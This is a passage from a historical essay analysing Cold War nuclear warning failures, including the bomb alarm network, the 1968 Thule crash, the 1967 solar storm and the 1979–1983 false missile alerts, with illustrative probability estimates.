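Now suppose that the fault behind the silence is a power cut, and that power cuts cause false reds 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 4.5:

$$0.009\times\frac{0.90}{0.20}\approx 0.04$$

The probability of an attack is now only about 4%. The table adds two more cases, also with invented figures. It is based on the assumption that, for any given cause of the silence, each alarm goes wrong independently of the other.

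| Alarm reading during the silence | Attack probability if 1% of faults cause a false red | Attack probability if 20% of faults cause a false red |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm available | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| One alarm, red | 45% | 4% |
| Two alarms, both red | 99% | 15% |
| One alarm, not red | 0.09% | 0.11% |

An engineer who had watched the system for years could have measured the 1% correctly and still been wrong about the day of the blackout. The power would have been on for most of that time, when nobody at headquarters needed the alarm to work out why communications had stopped. The useful figure is how often the alarm goes wrong when the lines are already dead, and Western Union could have learned that only by cutting the power and watching the displays.

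The two-alarm case is the closest to what happened in 1965. Two red signals make an attack almost certain at the lower error rate, but still unlikely at the higher one. If, at the higher rate, one design mistake affects every alarm in the same way, the second signal adds no evidence and the probability of an attack stays at 4%.

The bottom row shows that if the alarm does not turn red, the probability of an attack falls to about 0.1 per cent, and the error rate hardly affects this result. In this example, the alarm is therefore much more reliable as evidence against an attack than for one, provided that the enemy would have hit a place with sensors.

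### The bombers over Thule

Phillips writes that by 1968 NORAD had three ways of hearing from Thule: direct radio, the bomb alarm, and radio messages relayed by a B-52 flying nearby.

The bomber was part of SAC's airborne alert. Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013) explains that the Pentagon kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not catch the whole force on the ground. Crews near Thule could also act as witnesses, as in some accounts of the 1961 outage. They didn't depend on the base's cables or electricity, and they could look at the ground, try another radio frequency, and answer questions that a sensor's designers had not anticipated when they chose its tones.

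The Office of Civil Defense planned a cheaper version of the same idea for American cities. It would station observers, usually three, 50 to 100 miles from a likely target with compasses and stopwatches. By comparing bearings, they could locate an explosion 100 miles away to within about five miles. They would have been poor at judging its size. For a five-megaton bomb, an estimate based on the height of the cloud's top could be 30% of the true yield or nearly four times it. But even a report of no flash and no cloud would have been useful to a headquarters whose lines were dead.

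On 21 January 1968, the B-52 near Thule caught fire. PS Audio's *Command and Control*, an article from an audio equipment company, says that rubber cushions blocked a heating vent and ignited. The pilot tried to reach the base for an emergency landing, but conditions became too bad and the crew had to bail out, with no time to contact SAC headquarters. The empty aircraft flew over Thule and crashed on the sea ice seven miles away. Its fuel and the conventional high explosive in its four hydrogen bombs exploded. There was no nuclear explosion, but plutonium contaminated the area.

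### If one of the bombs had gone off

Sagan's counterfactual, which Phillips retells, supposes that the crash had caused a nuclear explosion. The direct radio link to Thule would have gone dead, the B-52 would have stopped transmitting, and the bomb alarm would have shown red. A single accident would have given NORAD three apparently separate reports, all consistent with a Soviet attack on the base and the bomber guarding it.

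The map of airborne alert routes that the president had approved showed no flight near Thule, because SAC had apparently changed the route without telling the White House. An official who wondered whether an American bomber might have caused the explosion could have checked the map and wrongly ruled out that possibility.

Phillips says that the bombs of the time were not guaranteed to be "one-point safe", meaning that they would produce no significant nuclear yield if a fire or crash set off the high explosive at a single point. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, both of its bombs were set to "safe", but the accident started the detonation sequence in each. The impact also left one bomb's switch in the "armed" position, according to the National Security Archive. A history of weapon safety released by the National Security Archive (2022) includes a laboratory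 safety official's view that the risk of an unintended detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". At Thule, the high explosive in all four bombs exploded without a nuclear yield, which is some evidence that the danger was small.

The scenario also seems to overstate the effects of the explosion. Phillips writes that a detonation even seven miles away would have cut off the base. System Development Corporation estimates that the blast from a one-megaton bomb would be noticeable out to 13 miles, where it would add one pound per square inch of pressure. Blast distances grow roughly with the cube root of a bomb's yield, so producing that pressure at seven miles would take about 150 kilotons. An accidental explosion that begins at one point would probably be far smaller. It might have shaken the base but left it able to report by radio. It might also have been too weak to trigger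 the alarm, since engineers had to adjust the sensors to detect the small test in Nevada. The full scenario would require either a large yield or a crash much closer to the base. A closer crash is easy to imagine, since the aircraft had just flown over the base.

Thule may also no longer have had a bomb alarm. The Air Force museum and Atlas Obscura both say that the network operated from 1961 to 1967. If it had closed by January 1968, an explosion could have cut off communications with the base and the aircraft but could not have triggered a red bomb alarm signal. Those dates may be approximate, though. NORAD did not declare the system operational until September 1962, so 1961 is at best the start of partial service. Computers Are Bad says only that the network ran until the late 1960s, and the Thule sensors may have stayed in use after others had closed. Sagan's account is some evidence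 that the alarm was still working, but it is the least certain of the three signals.

According to one story, the alarm did go off. J. Jason Wentworth contributed it to a website on Cold War communications, and he got it from a late friend, Gary Moore, who worked in the building where Thule's submarine cable came ashore. In this account, the B-52 struck the bomb alarm cable, a false report of a detonation reached the United States, and SAC raised its alert because it believed a nuclear bomb had hit Thule.

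Moore may have seen the crash, but he could not have seen SAC's displays, and his story reached print second-hand more than thirty years later. It also conflicts with how the alarm worked, because a severed cable should have shown yellow. The 1965 blackout proves that a circuit could turn red when it should not, so the story isn't impossible. But nothing in the other accounts of the crash supports it, and the simplest reading is that Thule lost some of its communications for a while and the story was exaggerated in retelling.

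The United States ended airborne alert the day after the crash, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. This removed the danger of another bomber crashing near the radar station, but it also meant that no bomber crew would be overhead to report that the station was still there.

### Detonation sensors on satellites

The Air Force museum says satellites and better communications had made the bomb alarm unnecessary by the late 1960s. To save money, the United States now puts its detonation sensors on military satellites that have other missions. Computers Are Bad lists the main ones as the GPS navigation satellites and the Defense Support Program satellites, which detect heat from missiles and other sources. The sensors look for the same double flash that the old photocells detected, and they check for other signs, such as a pulse of X-rays. Air absorbs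 X-rays, so that check helps mainly with explosions at very high altitude.

Satellites solve several of the older network's problems. They can cover the missile fields and the open country between cities, and a power cut in Ontario does not affect their sensors. But they still depend on ground stations and links that can fail.

Like the bomb alarm, the satellites register an explosion only after it has happened. If a headquarters loses contact with a base and the satellites detect no flash, a nuclear explosion probably did not cause the silence. An attack may still be under way, however, because missiles may be in flight, or an enemy may have cut the line with saboteurs, conventional bombs or a computer intrusion.

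A flash also doesn't show who caused it. If one of the bombs at Thule had exploded, a satellite with modern sensors could have correctly reported a nuclear detonation beside an American radar station. Laboratory analysis of the fallout might eventually have shown that the bomb was American, but not in the minutes available for deciding whether to retaliate.

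## The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967, radio noise from the sun swamped the radars at all three BMEWS stations, in Greenland, Alaska and England, and NORAD could no longer rely on them to show whether missiles were coming. Commanders suspected Soviet jamming, and SAC reportedly got more of its bombers ready to take off. The lines to the radars still worked, unlike in November 1961, when SAC lost its lines to radars that were working.

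Few people outside the Air Force knew of the incident until 2016, when Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues reconstructed it in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* from solar observations, old Air Force papers and the memories of people involved. Delores Knipp is a space physicist and retired Air Force officer. Several of her co-authors had also served in the Air Weather Service, the Air Force's forecasting branch.

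### How solar noise resembles jamming

A radar sends out a pulse and picks up its faint echo. Noise on the same frequency can hide the echo, whether it comes from an enemy transmitter or from the sun. A solar flare is a sudden release of magnetic energy above a group of sunspots. Some flares give off bursts of radio noise across a wide range of frequencies, which can include the 440 megahertz that the BMEWS radars used.

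The stations were thousands of kilometres apart, so a broken part at one could not explain trouble at all three. They also watched the polar route that Soviet missiles would take, so they were the stations an attacker would most want to blind. The solar storm produced a common-cause failure from outside the system, so a wiring diagram would not have shown the cause.

The flares also interfered with SAC's radio. Giant Talk, its main system for talking to aircraft, used high-frequency signals. On the sunlit side of the earth, X-rays from a flare make the lower ionosphere absorb these signals, just as nuclear explosions do. If the flares had cut headquarters off from its bombers and then from its radars, it would have had two false signs of attack.

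### The afternoon of 23 May

Observers had been following an unusually large and active group of sunspots for several days. According to *Benchmarks*, a geoscience magazine article (Pratt, 2017), NORAD's duty solar forecaster, Arnold Snyder, warned at that morning's briefing that the group might interfere with communications. The group then produced three flares in less than two hours. The times below show when each flare's X-rays peaked, in Universal Time.

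| Time | On the sun | On earth |
|---|---|---|
| 18:17 | First flare, with a small radio burst | A short-wave test signal in the United States still gets through |
| 18:46 | Second flare, visible in ordinary white light | Short-wave radio fades across the United States and the test signal disappears |
| 19:53 | Third flare, with by far the largest radio burst | Noise probably swamps the BMEWS radars |
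| 23:30 | Fast protons from the eruptions are reaching the earth | Short-wave radio begins to fail over the Arctic |
| 25 May | Clouds of solar plasma arrive | A severe magnetic storm begins |

A radio observatory at Sagamore Hill, Massachusetts, measured a peak of 373,000 solar flux units at 606 megahertz, the largest burst anyone had recorded. (One unit is 10⁻²² watts per square metre per hertz.) For comparison, Knipp and colleagues cite an estimate that mobile phone base stations may begin to have trouble at about 1,000 units if their antennas point at a rising or setting sun. Nobody was measuring the sun at 440 megahertz, the radars' frequency, but an instrument at 184 megahertz went off its scale. Because the readings were extreme both above and below the radars' frequency, it is safe to infer that the radars received extreme noise.

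The order of events is less certain. Knipp told CBS News (*Powerful solar storm triggered 1967 military alert*) that the second burst degraded SAC's communications with its aircraft and the third started to degrade the radars. In Pratt's account, the radars were jammed about an hour after the first flare, before a second flare produced the record burst. The measurements fit Knipp's order better, since the Sagamore Hill observers found that the third burst was by far the largest.

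Nuclear-armed bombers were already in the air on routine airborne alert, and the question was what to do with the rest. SAC exercises had four levels: in an Alpha, crews ran to their aircraft; in a Bravo, they also started the engines; in a Coco, they taxied to the runway; and in a Delta, they took off. (The Plattsburgh technician who described the 1961 alert remembered Alpha as the most dangerous level, so either he had the order backwards or real alerts used the words differently.) Knipp told Pratt that some crews seem to have gone as far as the runway, which would be a Coco. None of the additional bombers took off.

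### Telling the sun from a jammer

NORAD's command post asked its weather staff whether anything was happening on the sun. In the American Geophysical Union's press release about the research, *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016), Snyder recalls answering, "Yes, half the sun has blown away", and then giving the details more calmly. He also describes the observations that pointed to the sun. Each was useful because the two explanations predicted different observations.

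| Observation | If the sun caused the noise | If a jammer caused the noise |
|---|---|---|
| All three stations were in sunlight | Must be true | True about half the time in late May |
| The sun had just produced a huge flare | Very likely | A rare coincidence |
| The noise faded as the sun's radio emission faded | Expected | No reason to expect it |

The sunlight test was weaker than it sounds. In late May the sun never sets at Thule, and it is up for about 19 hours a day at Clear. Calculated sunrise and sunset times show that all three stations are in sunlight together for roughly half of each day, so jamming that began at a random hour would have had an even chance of matching the solar explanation. The test was valuable mainly because darkness at any of the noisy stations would have ruled out the sun as the cause of the noise there.

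The radars at a sunlit station also did not necessarily point at the sun. Knipp and colleagues calculate that Thule was particularly well aligned with the sun, but at Clear it was mid-morning and, according to Ray, the search radars faced north. The noise there presumably entered from the side or behind, where every antenna is still weakly sensitive. Designers knew about this weakness by 1964, when General Electric had a contract to study ways of cancelling such signals in BMEWS radars.

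The flare was much stronger evidence. Astronomers later counted only eight flares of at least comparable size between 1955 and 1969, two of them on this one afternoon, so a day with such a flare came about once in 800 days. If the jamming had nothing to do with the sun, the chance that it would fall on one of those days, with all three stations in sunlight, was about 1 in 1,600. An officer who at first thought a jammer 100 times as likely as the sun (an invented figure) should then have thought the sun 16 times as likely as a jammer. This calculation assumes that the Soviet Union had not been waiting for a flare to use as cover.

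The fading of the noise was also good evidence, but it came late because the sun's radio emission lasted for hours. Al Buckles, the emergency action controller on duty at SAC, recalls in National Geographic's *How Sun-Watchers Stopped World War III in 1967* that his team identified the cause after about ten minutes. If he is right, the fading probably confirmed a decision they had already made.

Sunset at Fylingdales offered another way to tell solar noise from jamming. The sun set there about 20 minutes after the third flare peaked, so solar noise should have stopped there while it continued at Thule. A Soviet jammer would have had no reason to stop at sunset. None of the published recollections mentions anyone checking this.

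Identifying the sun as the cause of the noise removed a reason to think that an attack had begun, so the probability of attack returned to roughly what it had been before. But until the noise ended, NORAD's BMEWS radars still could not reliably detect missiles crossing the Arctic.

### How close it came to war

The press release's title claims that the storm nearly took the United States to the brink of war, but there is much less evidence for this than for the diagnosis of the flare. The main sources are Air Weather Service papers from the early 1980s, which Knipp and colleagues quote secondhand from a 1995 conference paper. The quoted passage calls the episode a "near incident" and criticizes agencies outside the service for making "uninformed decisions" because they did not know about the sun, but it does not mention bombers.

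The evidence that SAC readied more aircraft comes from people's memories. Some of the paper's authors were present or took part in the later analysis. The paper also relies on online tributes to Colonel C. K. Anderson, who commanded the solar forecasters and died in 2015. According to the paper, people writing these tributes credited him and his staff with the information that calmed nerves and let aircraft engines cool. Pratt writes that there are no detailed accounts of what each SAC base did. None of these sources cites a SAC or NORAD log from the day, and Knipp still hoped in 2017 that more official documents would become accessible.

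The suggestion that the matter reached President Johnson is weaker still. It rests on a phrase in the Air Weather Service papers about "decisions being made at the highest levels of the US government". In context, the phrase explains why NORAD's warning systems matter and does not necessarily mean that anyone consulted the president that afternoon. National Geographic reports that nobody called the president and that for Buckles it was an ordinary day at work.

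Historians do not seem to have published a detailed challenge to the claim, and the best grounds for doubt come from people connected with the story. Knipp told CBS News that she did not know whether "we [were] on the verge or were cooler heads prevailing all along". When Gizmodo asked her whether war had been imminent, for *A Solar Flare Almost Sparked a Nuclear War in 1967*, she answered only that officers were making decisions over tens of minutes to hours and that the right information arrived in time. Pratt says commanders were confident of the cause within an hour, which fits Buckles's ten minutes if SAC's team reached its view first.

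One argument in the paper probably overstates the danger of a launch. Knipp and colleagues write that SAC crews trained to complete their mission unless clearly recalled, which would have been hard with such poor radio communication. That conflicts with positive control, under which bad radio would have made an American attack less likely. The paper's other concern, that a mass take-off could have provoked the Soviet Union, is sounder, and would have been in 1961 too.

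The people telling the story also had reason to stress its importance. In the 1980s the Air Weather Service was explaining why its solar work mattered, and several of the paper's authors had spent part of their careers on that work. SAC probably did ready some bombers, since the recollections agree on this and Power had done the same in 1961. But war would have started only if SAC had launched them and then either the United States had ordered an attack or the Soviets had reacted violently. Nothing in the published record shows that anyone was about to take those steps.

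### Causes the designers had not listed

BMEWS had already produced false alarms from causes its designers had missed. In 1957 the Air Force required a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. On 5 October 1960, days after Thule began operating, the rising moon set off the highest alarm level at NORAD. Officers dismissed the alarm because the computer predicted no impacts, and engineers then stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Test equipment, vehicles near the antennas, satellites and satellite fragments caused more false reports. Ray's history, which runs to 1964, describes a remedy for each cause, always introduced after the event, and does not mention solar noise.

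NORAD's display included indications of electronic countermeasures, the military term for jamming and similar methods, and the system sent nearly all of its display data to SAC and the Pentagon. None of the accounts of the 1967 storm describes what the displays showed that day. But anyone reading a display with an entry for jamming and none for solar activity would be more likely to suspect an enemy.

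An automated check can consider only the causes its designers included. Suppose a program in 1967 had covered only two causes of radar noise, a local breakdown and a jammer. With noise at all three stations, it would have rated simultaneous breakdowns very unlikely and chosen the jammer with great confidence. More accurate noise measurements would not have helped, because the actual cause, the sun, was not among the program's options.

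When someone at NORAD thought to ask about the sun, a forecaster was there to answer. A few years earlier, NORAD would have had no solar forecasters to consult, because the Air Weather Service began regular solar predictions only in the second half of 1964. Its Solar Forecast Center opened in autumn 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, then moved into NORAD's command complex inside Cheyenne Mountain and began working around the clock. By May 1967 it was receiving reports from four observatories in the United States and others in Greece and the Philippines.

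Solar interference with radar was already known by 1967. Radar operators had mistaken solar noise for enemy jamming in the Second World War, and the Air Force had set up its solar network partly because some of NORAD's radars suffered from such interference. An engineer could therefore have fed the observatories' reports into an automated check, but someone would first have had to recognise the need.

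After the storm the Air Force expanded the service. It planned a wider space environment support system in 1968, and in 1973 it moved the forecast centre to Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, where SAC had its headquarters. By 2016 its solar network had instruments at five sites, and the radio stations monitored eight fixed frequencies. Two of these, 410 and 610 megahertz, lie on either side of the old BMEWS frequency, where nobody was measuring in 1967.

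Forecasters send warnings directly to the military units that may need them. On 15 July 2002 the Air Force's space weather centre warned the 614th Space Operations Group about a large flare and its radio bursts. A NORAD radar site confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds", meaning that solar interference had made its radar show several incoming objects that did not exist. False targets may be worse than noise because operators could mistake them for an attack.

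Civilian radar operators can face the same ambiguity. In November 2015, bad radar data led Swedish air traffic controllers to restrict flights for about 90 minutes. Months later, reports circulated that hackers linked to Russian intelligence might have been responsible. According to The Register's *Swedish air controllers debunk cyber attack disruption theory* (2016), the aviation authority concluded that a solar flare was the cause. The disturbances had occurred when the radar antennas pointed at the sun, as would be expected if the flare had caused them.

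Forecasters can warn that a group of sunspots is dangerous, as Snyder did on the morning of the storm, but they cannot observe a radio burst before the radars receive it. The light from a flare and its radio noise both take about eight minutes to reach the earth, so a warning centre may see the interference before forecasters can explain it.

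## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

In 1980 NORAD tested its lines to other headquarters by continuously sending messages over them. If the messages stopped, the people at the other end knew the line had broken. In June a fault in these test messages caused American warning displays to show thousands of Soviet missiles, although the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none.

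### How a line test became an attack report

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), NORAD analysed data from its sensors and sent the results to three other command posts: SAC, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. When NORAD had nothing to report, it sent the same message with zeros for the numbers of attacking missiles. A device called a multiplexer assembled the messages. One of its chips failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, at random places in the message and at different command posts.

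The constant traffic partly solved the problem of silence, because staff could tell a dead line from a working one with nothing to report. But each test message was an attack warning with the numbers set to zero, so one wrong digit could turn a test into a report of an attack. Western Union had avoided this problem in the Bomb Alarm System by using separate tones to signal explosions.

In *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter that the false missiles never appeared on NORAD's own display because its data arrived by another route. NORAD's officers knew the most about what the sensors were detecting, but they could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

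Brown blamed the random 2s for all the false displays, but they can't explain the 9,000 missiles shown at Fort Ritchie on 28 May or the 6 shown at the Pentagon on 6 June. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, Brown reported in July that NORAD could not get the suspect 46-cent chip to fail again. Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence. The chip still remained the accepted explanation, and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, blamed both the chip and lax test procedures in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985).

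### The alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980

The display of 28 May lasted six seconds, and NORAD responded only by starting a technical investigation. A much longer one began at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, when SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. The count soon jumped to 200. SAC called NORAD, where staff had no sign of any launch. Within two minutes of the first missiles appearing on the display, SAC's duty controller had sent all the alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines.

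The display cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut down the engines but stay on board. Six minutes after the first false report, 2,020 land-based missiles appeared on the display, supposedly detected by BMEWS. After another six minutes, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles. Later it showed 220, all listed as having already hit their targets.

The duty officer at the Pentagon called a missile display conference, a routine telephone call among the command posts. He then raised it to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hart and Goldwater write that everyone had already concluded that the data were false, and that he raised the level to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. If so, it was a poor choice, because a threat assessment conference sets off measures to protect the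 command system. Pacific Command's flying command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. The president's emergency command aircraft near Washington had also taxied into position, but according to a fact sheet released by the National Security Archive, the senior watch officer held it there. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

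NORAD then ran its system in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the error and find its source. The error recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June. Engineers had added a program to catch this fault, but it did not stop the false messages. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 and Fort Ritchie's 2,020. NORAD declared that it had no confidence in the displays as soon as the command posts conferred. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the president's command aircraft did not move this time, but SAC again sent crews to start their engines. It ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display.

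Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained to Carter why SAC reacted the same way twice in four days to a fault that everyone knew about. SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air, so it had to get the ones on the ground ready after any missile warning, however unlikely the warning might seem afterwards. The duty officer gave the order, but his instructions required it and left him almost no discretion. SAC could take the order back, as it could with General Power's order in 1961.

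### What NORAD changed

NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and then changed the system at several points:

- Test messages took on a new format that described only the state of the line. Any outgoing message that gave a number of missiles would set off an alarm at NORAD.
- NORAD's staff got a display of what they were sending to the other command posts.
- New programs traced each message through its preparation, to check that what came out matched what went in.
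- Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's report with data that came directly from the sensors before he alerted the bombers.
- A telephone line stayed open between the command centres, so that staff could overrule a false display at once.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) said the new message format and error checks should prevent a repeat. It also noted that NORAD's commander now released all outgoing warnings, which added a human check but could delay a real warning. Brown told Carter that he did not want repeated false alarms to make people ignore a genuine warning. The controllers had seemed confused on 3 June even after they rejected the data, and Hart and Goldwater wondered whether they could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data.

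Other weaknesses took longer to fix. In September 1985, nearly twenty years after the Northeast blackout, NORAD's central command post was still waiting for a power supply that would keep its computers running through a power cut.

### Simulated missiles on live displays

The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked much more like a real attack. Software that simulated a Soviet strike was running in a test of NORAD's computers, and its output reached the live warning displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote in a letter published by the National Security Archive that his staff could not replicate the precise failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, and many accounts still repeat this, but the Archive calls it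 a distortion. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a $16 million offsite test facility.

Brown's account of the event is in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a memorandum by William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working and had detected nothing, and the satellites were working and had detected no launches. The officers concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. By then, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, the latter without the president aboard.

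Sources disagree about whether the nuclear forces raised their alert level. Brown told Carter that they had not. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns to take missiles off high alert, writes that missile crews went to their highest alert and bombers prepared for take-off. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that both forces went on full alert. Brown's account deserves more weight on a simple matter of fact, because he reported to the president within two weeks and had access to the records. But he was also defending the system, and SAC's own log would make the question easier to settle.

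The best-known story from these years may have happened on a different night. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, writes in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before telling Carter, but he was sure that the United States had to hit back, and he told Odom to check that SAC was launching its bombers. Odom then called back with a figure of 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to ring the president, Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

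The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979 when it published its collection, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely. The June alarm began shortly before three in the morning and lasted half an hour, long enough for three calls, whereas officers dismissed the November warning within six minutes. The figure 2,200 also contains only 2s and zeros, as the faulty chip's numbers usually did. Gates mentions exercise tapes, which were part of the November incident, so he or Brzezinski may have merged the two events.

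The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". In June, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert by raising their own. An official could only say that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

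### What Petrov knew

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite indicated that the United States had launched five land-based missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, which UPI (2019) identifies as part of Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system. He had a few minutes to tell his commanders whether the warning was real, and told them it was false.

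The false warning and its cause are better established than the rest of the story. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that later investigations traced the warning to sunlight reflecting off cloud tops. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad. Earlier that month, the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing almost 300 people.

By the usual account, Petrov relied partly on instinct and partly on the thought that the United States would not start a war with five missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites a book and a 1999 Washington Post article titled "I had a funny feeling in my gut" for this, not a Soviet record from that night. Only Petrov could know his reasons, and he may well have remembered them correctly, but people who turn out to be right often recall their reasons as clearer than they were.

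The argument about five missiles is good if surprise attacks are nearly always large. Suppose, with invented figures, that a satellite would show five or fewer missiles in half of all false alarms but in only 1 in 100 real attacks. If Petrov had put the probability of an attack at 50% before he saw the number of missiles, he should then have lowered it to about 2%. But an enemy attempting a decapitation strike might begin with a few missiles aimed at the leaders. If 1 in 5 real attacks began that way, he should have lowered the probability only to about 29%.

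It is harder to say what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists says in one passage that procedure would have led him to report an incoming attack, and in another that it would have led him to recommend launching Soviet missiles. A report would have gone to commanders who could ask for other evidence. The National Security Archive puts the warning time from American satellites at 25 to 30 minutes and from the BMEWS radars at about 15. If Soviet sensors gave similar warning, Petrov's superiors could have waited about ten minutes for the radars, which would have shown no missiles.

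It is not clear from these accounts that Petrov's superiors would have waited, but a later case gives some idea of how they might have responded. In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Russian nuclear forces went on full alert, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase he would have used to order a launch. Satellites monitoring the American missile fields detected no further launches, and Russian leaders declared a false alarm. A report of an attack could therefore reach the country's leader without leading to a launch, though 1995 was far less tense than 1983. Petrov's decision spared his superiors a dangerous quarter of an hour, but whether it prevented a war depends on what they would have done in that time.

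The table compares what the warning systems reported in each case with what people did about it.

| Date | What the machine reported | What people consulted that it had not | Time | Steps taken while the doubt lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack, with over 200 missiles from submarines | Direct satellite and radar data, which showed nothing | First anomalies within 1 minute; judged false in under 6 | Ten fighters and the president's command aircraft took off; sources disagree about nuclear forces |
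| 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200, then 2,020 missiles at SAC; 200, then 220 at the Pentagon | Direct sensor data, NORAD by telephone, and numbers that made no sense | Recognised as false in 2–3 minutes; conference ended after 32 | Bomber crews started engines; one command aircraft taxied; another took off after NORAD's all-clear |
| 6 June 1980 | 2,000 missiles at SAC, 6 at the Pentagon, 2,020 at Fort Ritchie | The same, plus knowledge of the fault three days earlier | NORAD rejected it after about 2 minutes; SAC's alert lasted 17 | Bomber crews started engines |
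| 26 September 1983 | 5 land-based missiles | The small size of the attack and, by the usual account, instinct | A few minutes | Petrov reported a false alarm before he knew that it was one |

Political context did little to show that any of these warnings was false. In 1983 it made a real attack seem more likely. It had helped more in October 1960, when the moon triggered a false warning from BMEWS, because an attack seemed unlikely while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

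### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

In the American cases, people relied mainly on checking satellite data against radar data, a method Hart and Goldwater call "dual phenomenology". Satellites and radars depend on different physics, so something that causes a false detection in one will seldom cause one in the other. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket motor in satellite data, but it gives a radar nothing to track.

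On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom notes in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the duty officer should technically have called a conference that included Brown and Brzezinski, but the staff considered it and decided against it. Odom was on a lower-level call, and he told Brzezinski that it had been "chilling" to wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

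Data from a second sensor also have to reach the people who need them by a separate path. In 1961 SAC had depended on NORAD for all its radar data. By 1980 the satellites and the newest coastal radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four command posts. The other sensors, including BMEWS, still sent theirs only to NORAD. When 2,020 missiles supposedly detected by BMEWS appeared on SAC's display, SAC's officers could check the satellite data themselves but had to ask NORAD about the BMEWS radars.

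An empty radar display is evidence against an attack only if the radar is working. Brown told Carter that the sensors had been operating normally in November 1979. In an earlier false alarm, on 28 October 1962 during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them. They reported that a missile was about to land near Tampa, Florida. Other radars covered the same area, but they were not operating, and NORAD learned that the report was false when no explosion came.

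Waiting for a second sensor takes time, and the least time is available when missiles come from nearby submarines. Both sensors can also correctly detect a launch that is no threat. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The calculated range of possible impact points for one of them seemed to include the United States, so NORAD called another threat assessment conference.

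### How far the record favours people

Brown thought that the events of 1979 and 1980 vindicated what he called "human safeguards", and Hart and Goldwater agreed that people had corrected the machine's mistake. People did correct it every time, but no attack took place, so these alarms tested only whether they would accept a false warning, and not whether they would dismiss a real one. A machine that labelled every warning false would also have been right every time, but it would have missed a real attack.

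The record is also short. NORAD held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and none of them led people to conclude that an attack was real. If each conference carried the same independent chance $p$ of that mistake, the largest value that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record is given by

$$(1-p)^{147}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 0.02$$

At that rate NORAD would make about two such mistakes a year. Most of these warnings were probably easy to dismiss, and only four in the two years reached a threat assessment conference, so the hard cases provide even less evidence. (A mistake at this stage would still not have been a launch, since other people had to approve one.)

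The list of faults is also incomplete. Until June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false data from its computers and communications, and its spokesmen could only estimate that it happened two or three times a year. The public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May until 2012. Above all, historians can study only the errors that did not end in nuclear war, because a war might well have left nobody to study the others. The record would therefore look equally reassuring whether people had judged well or had been lucky.

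People also caused some of the false alarms. NORAD's staff caused the 6 June alarm by trying to reproduce the first one on the live system. In 1962, the radar operators confused themselves with their own test. Norway announced its 1995 rocket launch in advance, but the notice never reached the Russians who needed it. Scott Sagan argues that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than the system's design. He also thinks that officers might have launched bombers if a false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

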